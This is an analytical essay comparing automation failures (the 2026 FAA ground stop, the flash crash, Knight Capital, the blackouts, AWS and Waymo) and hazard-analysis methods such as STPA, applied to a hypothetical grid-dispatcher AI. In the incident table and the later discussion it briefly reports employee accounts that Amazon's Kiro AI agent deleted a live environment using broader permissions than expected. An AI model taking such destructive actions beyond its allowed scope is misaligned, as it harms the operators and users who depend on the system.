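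The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, including 9,082 by major airlines, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. FlightAware, a tracking company, counted about 9,159 cancellations and 7,190 delays. The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations. Another 827 flights were diverted, 670 of them back to where they had started, according to Afar's *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop*. Over three days, cancellations passed 18,000 and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers. L3Harris's usual practice of working on remote sites during the day made the disruption worse, because a fault at that time would affect more flights. The FAA says it will reconsider that timing.

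The ground stop was a sensible choice given what the FAA knew at 15:54. The agency did not know the cause or how far the flood would spread, and flights from unaffected areas could have entered affected ones. A smaller stop might have been enough, since five centres were unaffected. Every aircraft landed safely, but nobody can say whether there would have been an accident without the stop.

The ground stop was also an easier choice for the FAA than for some of the companies in earlier incidents. The agency had clear authority to halt traffic and had done so nationwide in 2001 and 2023. Knight Capital, by contrast, had no procedure for disconnecting its trading system. Airlines and passengers bore most of the cost of the ground stop, whereas a company that suspends its own service loses business.

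The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, made a similar decision on a smaller scale that weekend, after a Microsoft outage disrupted its online services. When Microsoft began restoring its systems, the council kept those services closed and reopened them one at a time after checks, as Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes. Residents could still pay in person. The delay let staff look for unfinished transactions before new ones arrived.

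### Other outages that week

The Microsoft outage lasted about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. It affected e-mail and other services worldwide, and Brazil suspended court deadlines because lawyers could not reliably receive the codes they needed to file documents. More failures followed the ground stop. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* gives the organisations' explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
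|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect that let servers become overwhelmed under certain loads |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A temporary problem during scheduled maintenance of its classified network |

The hotel company Marriott International also had a major outage on 17 November. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not rule it out.

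Whether the cluster needs a special explanation depends on how many outages happen in a normal week. Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 18 November that his team had compared recent outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit", but not significantly, according to MeriTalk (2026). This weakens Marlin's argument, because journalists may have reported outages that they would have ignored in a quieter week. But Karas was describing the previous week, so his count may not include the failures of 16 and 17 November. A simple count also gives a brief website fault the same weight as a national ground stop.

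### The hurried-patching hypothesis

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had contributed indirectly. He said that AI tools can find security weaknesses in many systems very quickly, which puts companies and agencies under pressure to patch them all at once, and that older systems may not withstand so many changes. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems, but he did not blame AI.

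Officials denied that a cyberattack or AI agents had caused the outages. Microsoft said the same of its own, and Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, had played no part in the ground stop. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objected that organisations were ruling out an attack before they knew the cause. His criticism was fair in the first few days, when Duffy said the root cause was unclear, but later evidence about El Dorado makes the denial much more convincing for the ground stop.

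These denials do not contradict Warner, because a person can install a bad patch for a weakness that an AI tool found. His idea is plausible, but it fits the week's two largest failures poorly. L3Harris was replacing a copper line due to be discontinued, not fixing a security weakness, and the technician had first attempted the job more than three weeks earlier. Microsoft blamed a defect that was already in its software. Apple's update and the National Security Agency's maintenance could have involved urgent patches, but neither organisation has said so.

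Hurried patching could still be making outages more common over months, even if the increase might not show up when one week is compared with the previous year. To test this, investigators would need to know which outages followed a security patch, how much testing each patch had received, and whether an AI tool had found the weakness it fixed. The companies and agencies involved hold most of that information in private records.

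## What the cases share and where they differ

Power grids, stock markets, cloud computing, taxis and air traffic control use very different technology, so a weakness that several of them share probably comes more from how people and automation work together than from any one industry's equipment. The table compares nine incidents. It omits Amazon's retail outages of March 2026 because the company has disclosed too little about them.

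| Incident | First fault | What amplified it | What operators could see | Time to act | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Trees touched lines while FirstEnergy's alarm software was frozen | Relays disconnected overloaded lines | Accurate screens, but no alarms | About an hour, then a seven-minute cascade | The grid split into islands, some of which kept their power |
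| Flash crash, 2010 | No fault; a fund sold heavily with no price limit | Fast traders resold to each other, and other buyers withdrew | Falling prices, but not who was selling or why | About 13 minutes | A five-second automatic pause, after which prices steadied |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | Staff removed the new code from the other seven | Growing positions, but not their source | 45 minutes | Disconnection from the market |
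| Citigroup, 2022 | A trader typed a value into the wrong field | The trader overrode warnings without scrolling through them | 18 of 711 warnings, and a wrong figure that looked right | About 14 minutes of selling | The trader noticed by chance and cancelled |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Wind and solar output fell and the voltage rose | Plants disconnected, which raised the voltage further | Transmission voltages within limits | Half an hour of oscillations, then under 90 seconds | Spain and Portugal lost all power |
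| AWS outage, October 2025 | A race condition deleted a database's addresses | Backlogs, and health checks that removed working equipment | The source, after 50 minutes | None before the deletion, then over 14 hours of recovery | Engineers repaired the record and limited incoming work |
| Kiro deletion, December 2025 | An AI agent deleted a live environment, according to employees | Broader permissions than expected | Unknown | Unknown | Engineers restored the service, reportedly after 13 hours |
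| Waymo stoppages, December 2025 | A power cut darkened traffic lights | Stopped cars blocked others while requests queued | Single requests, but no alert for the surge | Over three hours from the first complaint | Waymo suspended its service |
| US ground stop, 2026 | A technician forced through a router installation on a faulty line | A backup line spread the flood of messages | Unstable radar and radio, but not the source | About 20 minutes before the FAA stopped departures | L3Harris blocked two sites |

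### Recurring patterns and their exceptions

Operators often lacked a key piece of information or had a misleading version of it. In Ohio the alarm program froze without warning, and at Citigroup a missing price produced a figure the trader expected to see. During the ground stop, staff knew the network was failing but not where the trouble came from. CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the contractor's operations centre in Florida could not immediately identify the address sending the messages. One source said the tracking system should have made the location obvious. AWS's October outage fits this pattern least well, because engineers found the source within an hour and recovery took most of the time.

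In five of the incidents, a safeguard for one part of the system removed something the whole system needed. The safeguards were relays in both blackouts, trading firms' automatic pauses in 2010, and health checks at AWS. Waymo's confirmation requests kept cars from crossing unchecked at junctions where the traffic lights were out, but left them stopped in traffic. Knight and Citigroup, by contrast, had too little local protection. A firm limit on their orders would have protected other traders as well as the firms themselves.

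Demands on people's attention also tended to peak when they had the least attention to spare. Waymo's assistants received too many requests, and a Citigroup desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts within six seconds. But in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, events moved too fast for anyone to be asked to act, and people had few decisions to make while prices were falling in the flash crash. The FAA reduced the demand on its controllers by keeping new flights on the ground.

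At Knight, an attempt at recovery caused further harm, because undoing the update spread the fault to seven more servers. In Spain, the measures that calmed the oscillations also raised the voltage, and repairing AWS's database brought back more work than other systems could handle. FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, did too little. They reasonably decided not to restart their computers, but they never cut off any load.

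The incidents ended more similarly than they began. In six of the nine, the situation improved after a person or a program stopped or limited something. The exceptions are the two blackouts, which continued until the grid broke up or collapsed, and the Kiro deletion, where the harm was already done.

### How well Perrow's theory fits

Perrow's theory describes accidents in which several small failures interact unexpectedly, confuse the operators and spread before anyone can recover. AWS's October outage fits well, because programs meant to back each other up interfered with each other and left engineers with an unfamiliar overload. The ground stop also fits, because a fibre fault, a forced installation, old routers and a backup line combined at one remote site to disrupt 17 control centres. The Iberian blackout fits too, although engineers already understood why losing those plants would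 raise the voltage.

In the flash crash, programs interacted in a tightly coupled market, and no part had failed. The crash fits Leveson's account of a system accident better than Perrow's, which starts from failures.

Knight and the 2003 blackout are harder to classify under Perrow's theory. Several faults interacted in each, but Perrow excludes accidents that stem from large and avoidable mistakes. Knight had no check on its installations and no limit that could stop orders, and the task force that investigated the blackout called it preventable. Citigroup, Kiro and Waymo fit the theory poorly because their failures were fairly simple: a number in the wrong field, a deletion that permissions should have prevented, and more requests than 70 people could answer.

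Only three of the nine cases fit well, and that count depends on judgements made after the accidents. Perrow saw the same difficulty in his own work. In a note quoted in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), he concedes that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He wrote that a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and systems he had not examined. He had not examined most of the systems in the table, but the concepts are still loose.

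"Tightly coupled", for example, covers two different situations. In Ohio, 61 minutes passed between the first of the three line losses and the loss of Sammis-Star. That gives an operator who knows a line is down a fair amount of time to respond, but FirstEnergy's operators did not report a computer problem until 15:42, after all three lines had been lost. In Spain, the final 38 seconds were too short for manual control, however well informed the operators were. Better information could have given the operators in Ohio more time to respond, whereas Spain needed faster equipment or a wider margin.

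### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began asking why some organisations with hazardous technology rarely had serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and electricity companies, and the psychologist Karl Weick joined the work. One recollection in *Organizing for Reliability* describes these organisations as taking risks under time pressure and using different authority structures in normal, busy and emergency periods, and the best of them as nearly free of error. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

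La Porte and Roberts credited technical skill, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a willingness to learn. Weick and his colleagues emphasised habits of attention, such as treating small anomalies as signs of a larger problem and letting whoever has the most relevant expertise decide in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If this school is right, organisations can avoid system accidents despite complexity and tight coupling.

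In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators knew that the alarms sometimes failed and had come to accept it, which is what high-reliability researchers warn against. The FAA is a harder case, because air traffic control was one of the original models of high reliability. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator quoted in WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*, said the agency is normally very good at adapting, for instance by passing traffic to a neighbouring facility. The agency still had that skill on 13 November but could not use it, because the fault had affected both the primary and backup systems it depended on across the network. Even so, every aircraft landed safely, and a high-reliability theorist could fairly count that as a success.

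Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of dangerous near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, although no weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. Leveson and colleagues admire the research but think its findings could reflect either luck or strong defences. They see the same problem in aviation, where one side can point to a crash and the other to the falling number of crashes. Neither school had specified what evidence would prove it wrong.

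### Loose definitions, and reliability without safety

Leveson and her co-authors criticise both schools. Against Perrow, they point out that aircraft and nuclear weapons, which he classed as complex and tightly coupled systems, have very good accident records, while mining and oil refining, which he thought less prone to system accidents, have been dangerous. This objection only partly succeeds, because Perrow expects system accidents to be rare, and most accidents in mines and refineries may be ordinary component failures. But that defence makes his theory hard to refute, because a good safety record is weak evidence against a theory that predicts only rare accidents at unspecified times.

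Leveson and colleagues' complaint about definitions is stronger. Perrow lists features of complex systems without defining complexity precisely, and he classifies whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time and coupling through shared data. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft. During the ground stop, air traffic had enough slack for controllers to land 3,500 flights safely, but the telecommunications network underneath it had so little that a problem at one site could disrupt air traffic across most of the country. Labeling air traffic control as a whole either loosely or tightly coupled would therefore misdescribe one of these two parts.

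The two schools also disagree about redundancy. Leveson and her colleagues think each is right about a different kind of failure. A spare part helps when parts fail at random, but not when the spare shares the design error, and it can add interactions of its own. FirstEnergy's backup server stopped because it ran the same frozen program as the first. According to AVweb, Senator Tammy Duckworth called redundancy "a requirement" in aviation at the Senate hearing on the ground stop. The FAA had a backup line at El Dorado, and that line carried the flood. Removing the hazard, simplifying the design or separating its parts is often cheaper and more effective than redundancy. Spain could do some of this by running its grid at a lower maximum voltage.

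Perrow and the high-reliability researchers tend to treat accidents as failures of reliability. For an engineer, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety means freedom from unacceptable losses. The relays in Ohio were reliable, but they helped to black out the north-east. By contrast, the FAA's ground stop made air travel unreliable for four hours to keep it safe.

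Leveson and colleagues point out that a sailor can call off a landing without knowing what the rest of the ship is doing, because the decision can only make things safer. In other settings stopping can cause harm, so someone has to know what else depends on the thing being stopped. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Knight's staff could safely have had the same power as the sailor, because disconnecting one firm would have done little harm to the market. But when many trading firms stopped at once in 2010, shares lost their buyers. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops to protect its passengers may block an ambulance.

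High-reliability practices may also be hardest to maintain when an organisation needs them most. The organisations in the early studies knew their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. In 2009, Leveson and her colleagues wrote that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. The ground stop happened when the FAA was finally replacing the network. For commercial firms, constant change is normal and safety competes with other goals, whereas the Berkeley researchers mostly studied organisations in which safety was the mission or close to it.

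### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from past disasters. They argue that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons, and call it a misconception that such disasters are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, ran a stress test that showed how a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. It responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed it.

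The nine incidents can be sorted by whether there was an earlier warning:

- **Investigators found a clear warning.** FirstEnergy's operators had known the alarms to fail. Knight had sent mistaken orders in 2011, and a 2020 audit had told Citigroup that managers were not checking overrides. Spain had repeatedly breached its voltage limits. An inspector general traced an FAA outage in 2009 to a misconfigured router.
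- **An earlier event gave a partial warning.** DynamoDB's 2015 outage showed that overload could prolong a recovery, but not that two Enactors could collide.
- **The record is disputed.** Employees described an earlier disruption involving an Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denies that it happened at AWS.
- **No clear warning has come to light.** The fund behind the large sale in 2010 had made a comparable trade that year without a crash, and Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts.

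Five of the nine incidents had clear warnings, which supports Kroll and colleagues. The true number may be higher, because regulators and official panels could demand records in all five cases, whereas nobody has published an independent investigation of the Kiro deletion or a full one of the Waymo stoppages.

We can only infer Perrow's answer from his other work. He would probably agree with Kroll and colleagues about most of the five disasters they open with: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger. He did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or Challenger as system accidents. They would disagree over cases like Three Mile Island, where a similar accident at Davis-Besse had been a warning. Perrow would probably reply that knowing about each hazard is different from foreseeing how they will combine, and that organisations receive far more warnings than they can act on.

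The ground stop partly supports both sides. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) quotes Bryan Bedford as saying that the agency had "learned about a vulnerability in the system". The FAA may well not have known exactly how a faulty fibre line could affect 17 centres, but it already knew the danger of careless contractors. Besides the misconfigured router in 2009, contract workers had caused the 2023 nationwide stop by deleting critical files. Matthew Hampton, a former assistant inspector general, told reporters that the FAA had a long history of overseeing contractors poorly.

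The main weakness in the answer attributed to Perrow is that people can prevent an accident without foreseeing all of it. Trimming trees would probably have kept FirstEnergy's lines in service even if nobody had imagined that the alarm program would freeze. Citigroup needed only to copy the limit its New York desk already had. In both cases, dealing with one known hazard would have stopped a sequence of events that nobody had predicted.

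Kroll and colleagues argue that a warning changes the outcome only if the organisation has agreed in advance to treat it as decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, a practice at large technology companies in which managers set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, its developers postpone new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately difficult and includes a written review. Waymo had no comparable public threshold for suspending its service on 20 December, and its staff had to weigh passengers' trips against blocked streets while the queue was growing.

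### What a collection of failures cannot show

All nine incidents are failures, and most are famous. They can show how accidents happen but not how often, because they leave out the control rooms, trading desks and data centres that had the same weaknesses but no accident. Research on high reliability has the opposite flaw, because it studied organisations with good records. As Leveson and colleagues note, this cannot establish that those organisations' practices caused their success.

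A list of the warnings that came before accidents can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of 1,000 control rooms have known problems with their alarms. In a given year, 1 per cent of these 500 have a serious accident, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. That makes five accidents with a warning and one without. An investigator who studied only the six accidents would find an ignored warning in five of them and might think the managers were reckless. Yet 495 of the 500 rooms with bad alarms had no accident that year. The warnings were still worth acting on, because a serious accident was five times as likely in those rooms, but it was unlikely in any one of them that year.

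Successful interventions are rarely recorded. If a grid operator sheds load in time, a few thousand customers lose power for an hour and nobody appoints a task force. If a trader reads the pop-up and clicks "Cancel all", the regulator issues no final notice. We therefore can't tell from these incidents how often people rescue automated systems, and any comparison of human and automated failures that omits these rescues will be unfair to people.

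Some of the cases include a comparison between a failure and something that worked, which is better evidence than the overall count. Portugal required more of its renewable plants to help control voltage than Spain did, and it had no voltage problem of its own. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit that its London desk lacked. These comparisons are not experiments, since the two grids also differed in other ways.

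Hindsight distorts the judgement of individual decisions as well. Readers of the Ohio transcripts know that the callers were right, but the operator who answered at 15:19 did not, and even the caller's colleagues soon doubted their own data. Departing from a procedure sometimes prevents an accident and sometimes causes one, and Leveson and colleagues observe that the information needed to tell which is usually available only afterwards. Blame then tends to fall on whoever touched the system last. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Kroll and colleagues cite, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term could apply to both the Citigroup trader and the El Dorado technician, though each also made a real mistake.

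Hindsight can also make people's decisions look better. The FAA's decision to stop departures looks wise partly because the network stayed unstable for hours. If L3Harris had found the two sites in ten minutes, the same decision, made on the same information, might have looked like an overreaction.

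## Finding hazards with accident models

Engineers who carry out a hazard analysis try to list the ways a system could cause harm before anyone depends on it, when changes are still cheap. Unlike accident investigators, they do not know the outcome when they begin. What they find depends partly on how they think accidents happen. Engineers who blame accidents on broken parts will look for parts that could break, and may overlook harmful interactions between working parts, such as those between trading programs in the flash crash.

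### Fault trees and failure modes

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, and the analyst repeatedly asks what could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Suppose a control room loses its alarms if its main and backup servers both fail, or if their shared power supply fails. If each server fails on one day in 100, independently of the other, both fail on one day in 10,000. If the power supply fails on one day in 1,000, the room loses its alarms on about 11 days in 10,000, and the power supply accounts for ten of them. This calculation assumes that the servers fail independently, but FirstEnergy's servers did not in 2003.

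Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from components up to the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the analyst divides the system into components, notes what each one does, and lists how it might fail, why, and how the failure would affect the system. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. Failures that are harder to detect usually get a higher detectability score, so hidden faults rank higher. In a car's collision avoidance system, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4, or 80.

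Both methods suit parts that wear out or break, but they can miss an accident in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in *STPA Handbook*. A car hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the device disabled them. They would not start at the other end, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

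A fault tree for "the car will not start after the crossing" might include a flat battery, a broken starter motor and a faulty anti-theft device. If each fault had a one in 1,000 chance of stopping a given car, a ferry carrying 30 hire cars would have one stuck car about every eleven crossings. With the anti-theft device working, all 30 would be stuck after every crossing. An FMEA of the device would list failing to disable a stolen car and disabling a car that had not moved, but the device did neither. An analyst who happened to think of ferries could add them to either analysis, but both methods direct attention to failures, and nothing here had failed.

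### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It sends control actions to the process it controls and receives feedback about the results. It chooses these actions using a process model, which is its current picture of the process. For a person, this model is a set of beliefs. Accidents happen when control fails to keep the system within safe limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This can happen because a part breaks or because a process model does not match reality. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates the second cause with a lander accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

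STAMP is a way of thinking about accidents, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that engineers build on it to look for future ones. Perrow classified whole industries, whereas an STPA analyst examines a single design. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system decide which losses are unacceptable. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint.
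2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
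4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might act unsafely, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

For the hire cars, the command is "disable the car", and an analyst would look for situations where the device should not give it. A list of things that can move a car with its engine off would include thieves, tow trucks and ferries.

In STPA, the analyst assumes the worst case and must not dismiss an unsafe action on the grounds that a safeguard should catch it, since the safeguard may fail when it is needed. Citigroup's $444 billion basket passed through several safeguards of this kind.

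### A hypothetical assistant for a grid dispatcher

Suppose a grid company installs an AI assistant that recommends which power lines a dispatcher should connect or disconnect. Three identical lines, A, B and C, supply a city that uses 900 MW, and each can carry 500 MW. Any two lines can supply the city, at 450 MW each, but one line alone would be badly overloaded.

The losses to prevent are injuries, damaged equipment and power cuts. Two hazards could lead to them: a line carrying more than its limit, or a line being live while people are working on it. The matching constraints are that no line may exceed its limit or be live during work.

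In the control loop, the dispatcher sends commands to circuit breakers, which connect or disconnect the lines. Sensors send breaker positions and power flows to a computer, which passes them to the dispatcher's screen and to the assistant. The assistant updates its model of the grid and displays a recommendation. The dispatcher either rejects it or accepts it, which sends the command. Repair crews report to the dispatcher by telephone. Outside this loop, managers set the rules for using the assistant, and its supplier sends updates.

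Drawing the loop already reveals a gap, because the assistant never receives the crews' reports. The assistant's recommendation may also seem to be information instead of a control action, since the dispatcher can refuse it. Leveson and Thomas think such labels seldom affect the results, because the analyst examines faulty information in the fourth step anyway.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
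|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not recommend reconnecting line B, which is ready for use, when demand reaches 1,050 MW and A and C carry 525 MW each | Overload |
| Given | The assistant recommends disconnecting line A while B is out of service | Overload |
| Wrong time or order | The dispatcher reconnects line B before the repair crew has left it | Live line |
| Wrong duration | The assistant keeps "disconnect line A" on the screen after B has gone out of service | Overload |

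Only an action that lasts for some time can have the wrong duration. A recommendation stays on the screen until the assistant withdraws it, which could be too early or too late. This error does not apply to a single command to open a breaker.

The assistant might recommend disconnecting line A at the wrong moment because its data are stale. Line B disconnects, but the link that reports its breaker position has failed, and the computer keeps supplying the last value it received. The assistant's process model still has B in service, so disconnecting A looks safe. In 2003, MISO's software also used a model that showed disconnected lines as still in service.

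A requirement should be specific enough to test, such as "The assistant must not display a recommendation that depends on a reading more than ten seconds old, and must tell the dispatcher which reading is missing." "The assistant must use accurate data" would be too vague. In a simulator, testers can freeze the readings from line B, disconnect the line, and check that the recommendation disappears in time. They should measure a reading's age from when the sensor took it, because otherwise an old value that the computer resends every second will seem new. Withholding a recommendation may leave the dispatcher without one they need, so the assistant must report the missing reading.

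The dispatcher might reconnect line B too early after getting out of the habit of checking. Demand is rising, the repair is scheduled to end at 15:00, and at 15:01 the assistant recommends reconnecting the line. The dispatcher is supposed to telephone the crew first. But the assistant's last 400 recommendations were correct, so the dispatcher accepts this one without calling, while the crew is running late and still at work.

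The company could require the control system to block reconnection of a line under repair until the dispatcher enters a code from the crew leader, who gives it only after everyone has left the line. Telling dispatchers to be careful would rely on the same attention that has lapsed. Testers can check the requirement by trying missing, wrong and expired codes on every line.

For recommendations that have no such simple lock, the company could plant wrong ones in simulator sessions and count how many the dispatchers reject, but a short test would prove little. A dispatcher who misses one planted error in ten would still catch all 20 errors in a 20-error test about 12 per cent of the time, and people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

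The analyst also has to consider correct commands that are not carried out. If the dispatcher sends a command to disconnect a line but the breaker sticks, the screen must show the breaker's real position, not just the command. At Three Mile Island, a valve indicator showed operators only the command.

### Ordinary variation and everyday work

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from normal work. The analyst describes each task, what it needs and produces, and how much its timing and quality usually vary, then looks for how these variations could combine. In the grid example, a repair may finish 20 minutes early or 40 minutes late. Dispatchers may update the repair schedule immediately or at the end of a shift, and a shift handover may take five minutes or fifteen. Each of these variations is normal, but if a late repair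 coincides with an outdated schedule and a long handover, the assistant may advise a dispatcher who has not yet heard about the delay to reconnect the line. Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered FRAM, STPA and two older methods for an automatic emergency braking system and discussed combining them.

Human error analysis looks more closely at what people do. The analyst breaks a job into steps and examines how a person might skip each step, do it wrongly or do it too late. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* extends one such method, SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Analysis), to jobs that people share with AI. The list of steps then has to include those the AI performs, such as monitoring a reading or proposing an action, and the points where a person reviews them. The analyst also considers what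 makes mistakes more likely, such as how rarely the person has to step in and how little time they have to take over.

This approach helps mainly by revealing how people really work. When the consultant Dominic Furniss studied intensive care units, he found that experienced nurses sometimes gave urgent, lower-risk drugs without a prescription because no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, and the nurses did not want managers to know. An AI prescribing system based on the written rules would have blocked the practice and might have delayed treatment. The article describing this case promotes a service that Furniss's firm sells and gives no measured results, but the example fits the grid assistant well. If crews with poor phone reception habitually send their code before they leave the line, the lock will pass every engineering test and still fail to protect them. An analyst is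 unlikely to discover this habit without talking to the crews.

### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The results of published comparisons are more mixed.

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a collision avoidance system that one of them had previously analysed with STPA. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were the same, so the two methods together found 30 different hazards, and either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of them. The researchers concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

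This contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do, but the counts should be interpreted with some caution. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards, and to describe states of the whole system rather than faults in its parts. The 22 items in the STPA analysis include consequences of a failed object detector, and Leveson and Thomas would probably treat that failure as a cause to examine later. The results may also have depended as much on the analysts as on the methods.

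*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a test in which 21 students analysed three systems. Their average effectiveness was 12 per cent higher with STPA than with FMEA and 21 per cent higher than with fault trees. But STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. The students did not find any of the three techniques significantly easier to understand or use.

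The experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more but weakens the claim that it costs less. Leveson and Thomas also expect savings from finding design errors before engineers have to rebuild anything, but a short student exercise cannot measure those savings.

A blind test would be more convincing, because analysts who do not know about a past accident cannot work backwards from it. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides, mentions a study by EPRI that tested several methods this way on a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system. Leveson and Thomas say that in some cases like this only STPA found the cause of the accident, but they do not say how many cases there were or how the other methods performed.

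### Recent uses on AI systems

STPA appeals to people who study AI partly because it can find hazards even when no part has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The grid assistant would be an example if its training data had not included repair crews.

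Two projects concern AI that advises operators about leaking hydrogen. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, discuss a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. The AI predicts 200 seconds ahead whether the gas will be concentrated enough to burn, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes using STPA in designing a similar tool. It recommends considering safety early, because late design changes are expensive.

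Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply a different method to a hypothetical AI assistant that suggests to air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They map how the controller and the AI each observe the situation and decide, then look for problems wherever information passes between them. For example, the AI's suggested sequence might keep changing, or the controller might take too long to understand it.

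They then describe two opposite reactions to repeated incomprehensible advice. A controller may start ignoring the assistant, even when it is right, or may follow it without understanding it. These reactions need different remedies, and either could also occur with the grid assistant. A dispatcher who ignores it would miss a useful warning, and one who follows it blindly might disconnect the wrong line. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring how often operators accept recommendations, since an unusual pattern could reveal either problem.

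STPA is also difficult to apply to AI that controls equipment directly. An engineer can read the rules of a conventional controller and look for flaws, but a trained neural network has no comparable list of rules, so the analyst has to reinterpret the steps of STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

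### Limits and the defenders' replies

The results depend on the analysts. Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but an analyst can still miss dangerous situations within each type. Someone who has never worked with repair crews might omit the live line. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for scenarios, intended to help new analysts who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. This should make omissions easier to notice, but reviewers still need to understand the work being analyzed.

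STPA also does not produce probabilities. If the grid company could afford only one improvement, it could not use the analysis to judge whether stale data or an inattentive dispatcher was the more likely problem, and it would need a simulation to estimate how far an overload might spread. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense only for things that vary randomly, and that software and people do not. They suggest ranking the results by the losses each could lead to. A guide from the Finnish research centre VTT describes extensions for setting priorities, including risk priority numbers like those in FMEA.

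Flehmig and colleagues propose adding a factor to the standard risk calculation, which lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and consequences. The factor ranges from 0 to 2 and represents how well the AI, its operators and the organisation work together, with values above 1 increasing the risk. It is a useful reminder that a reliable AI may be dangerous when untrained staff operate it. But the paper does not provide a tested way to measure the factor, and giving a judgement a value such as 1.3 can make it seem more certain than it is.

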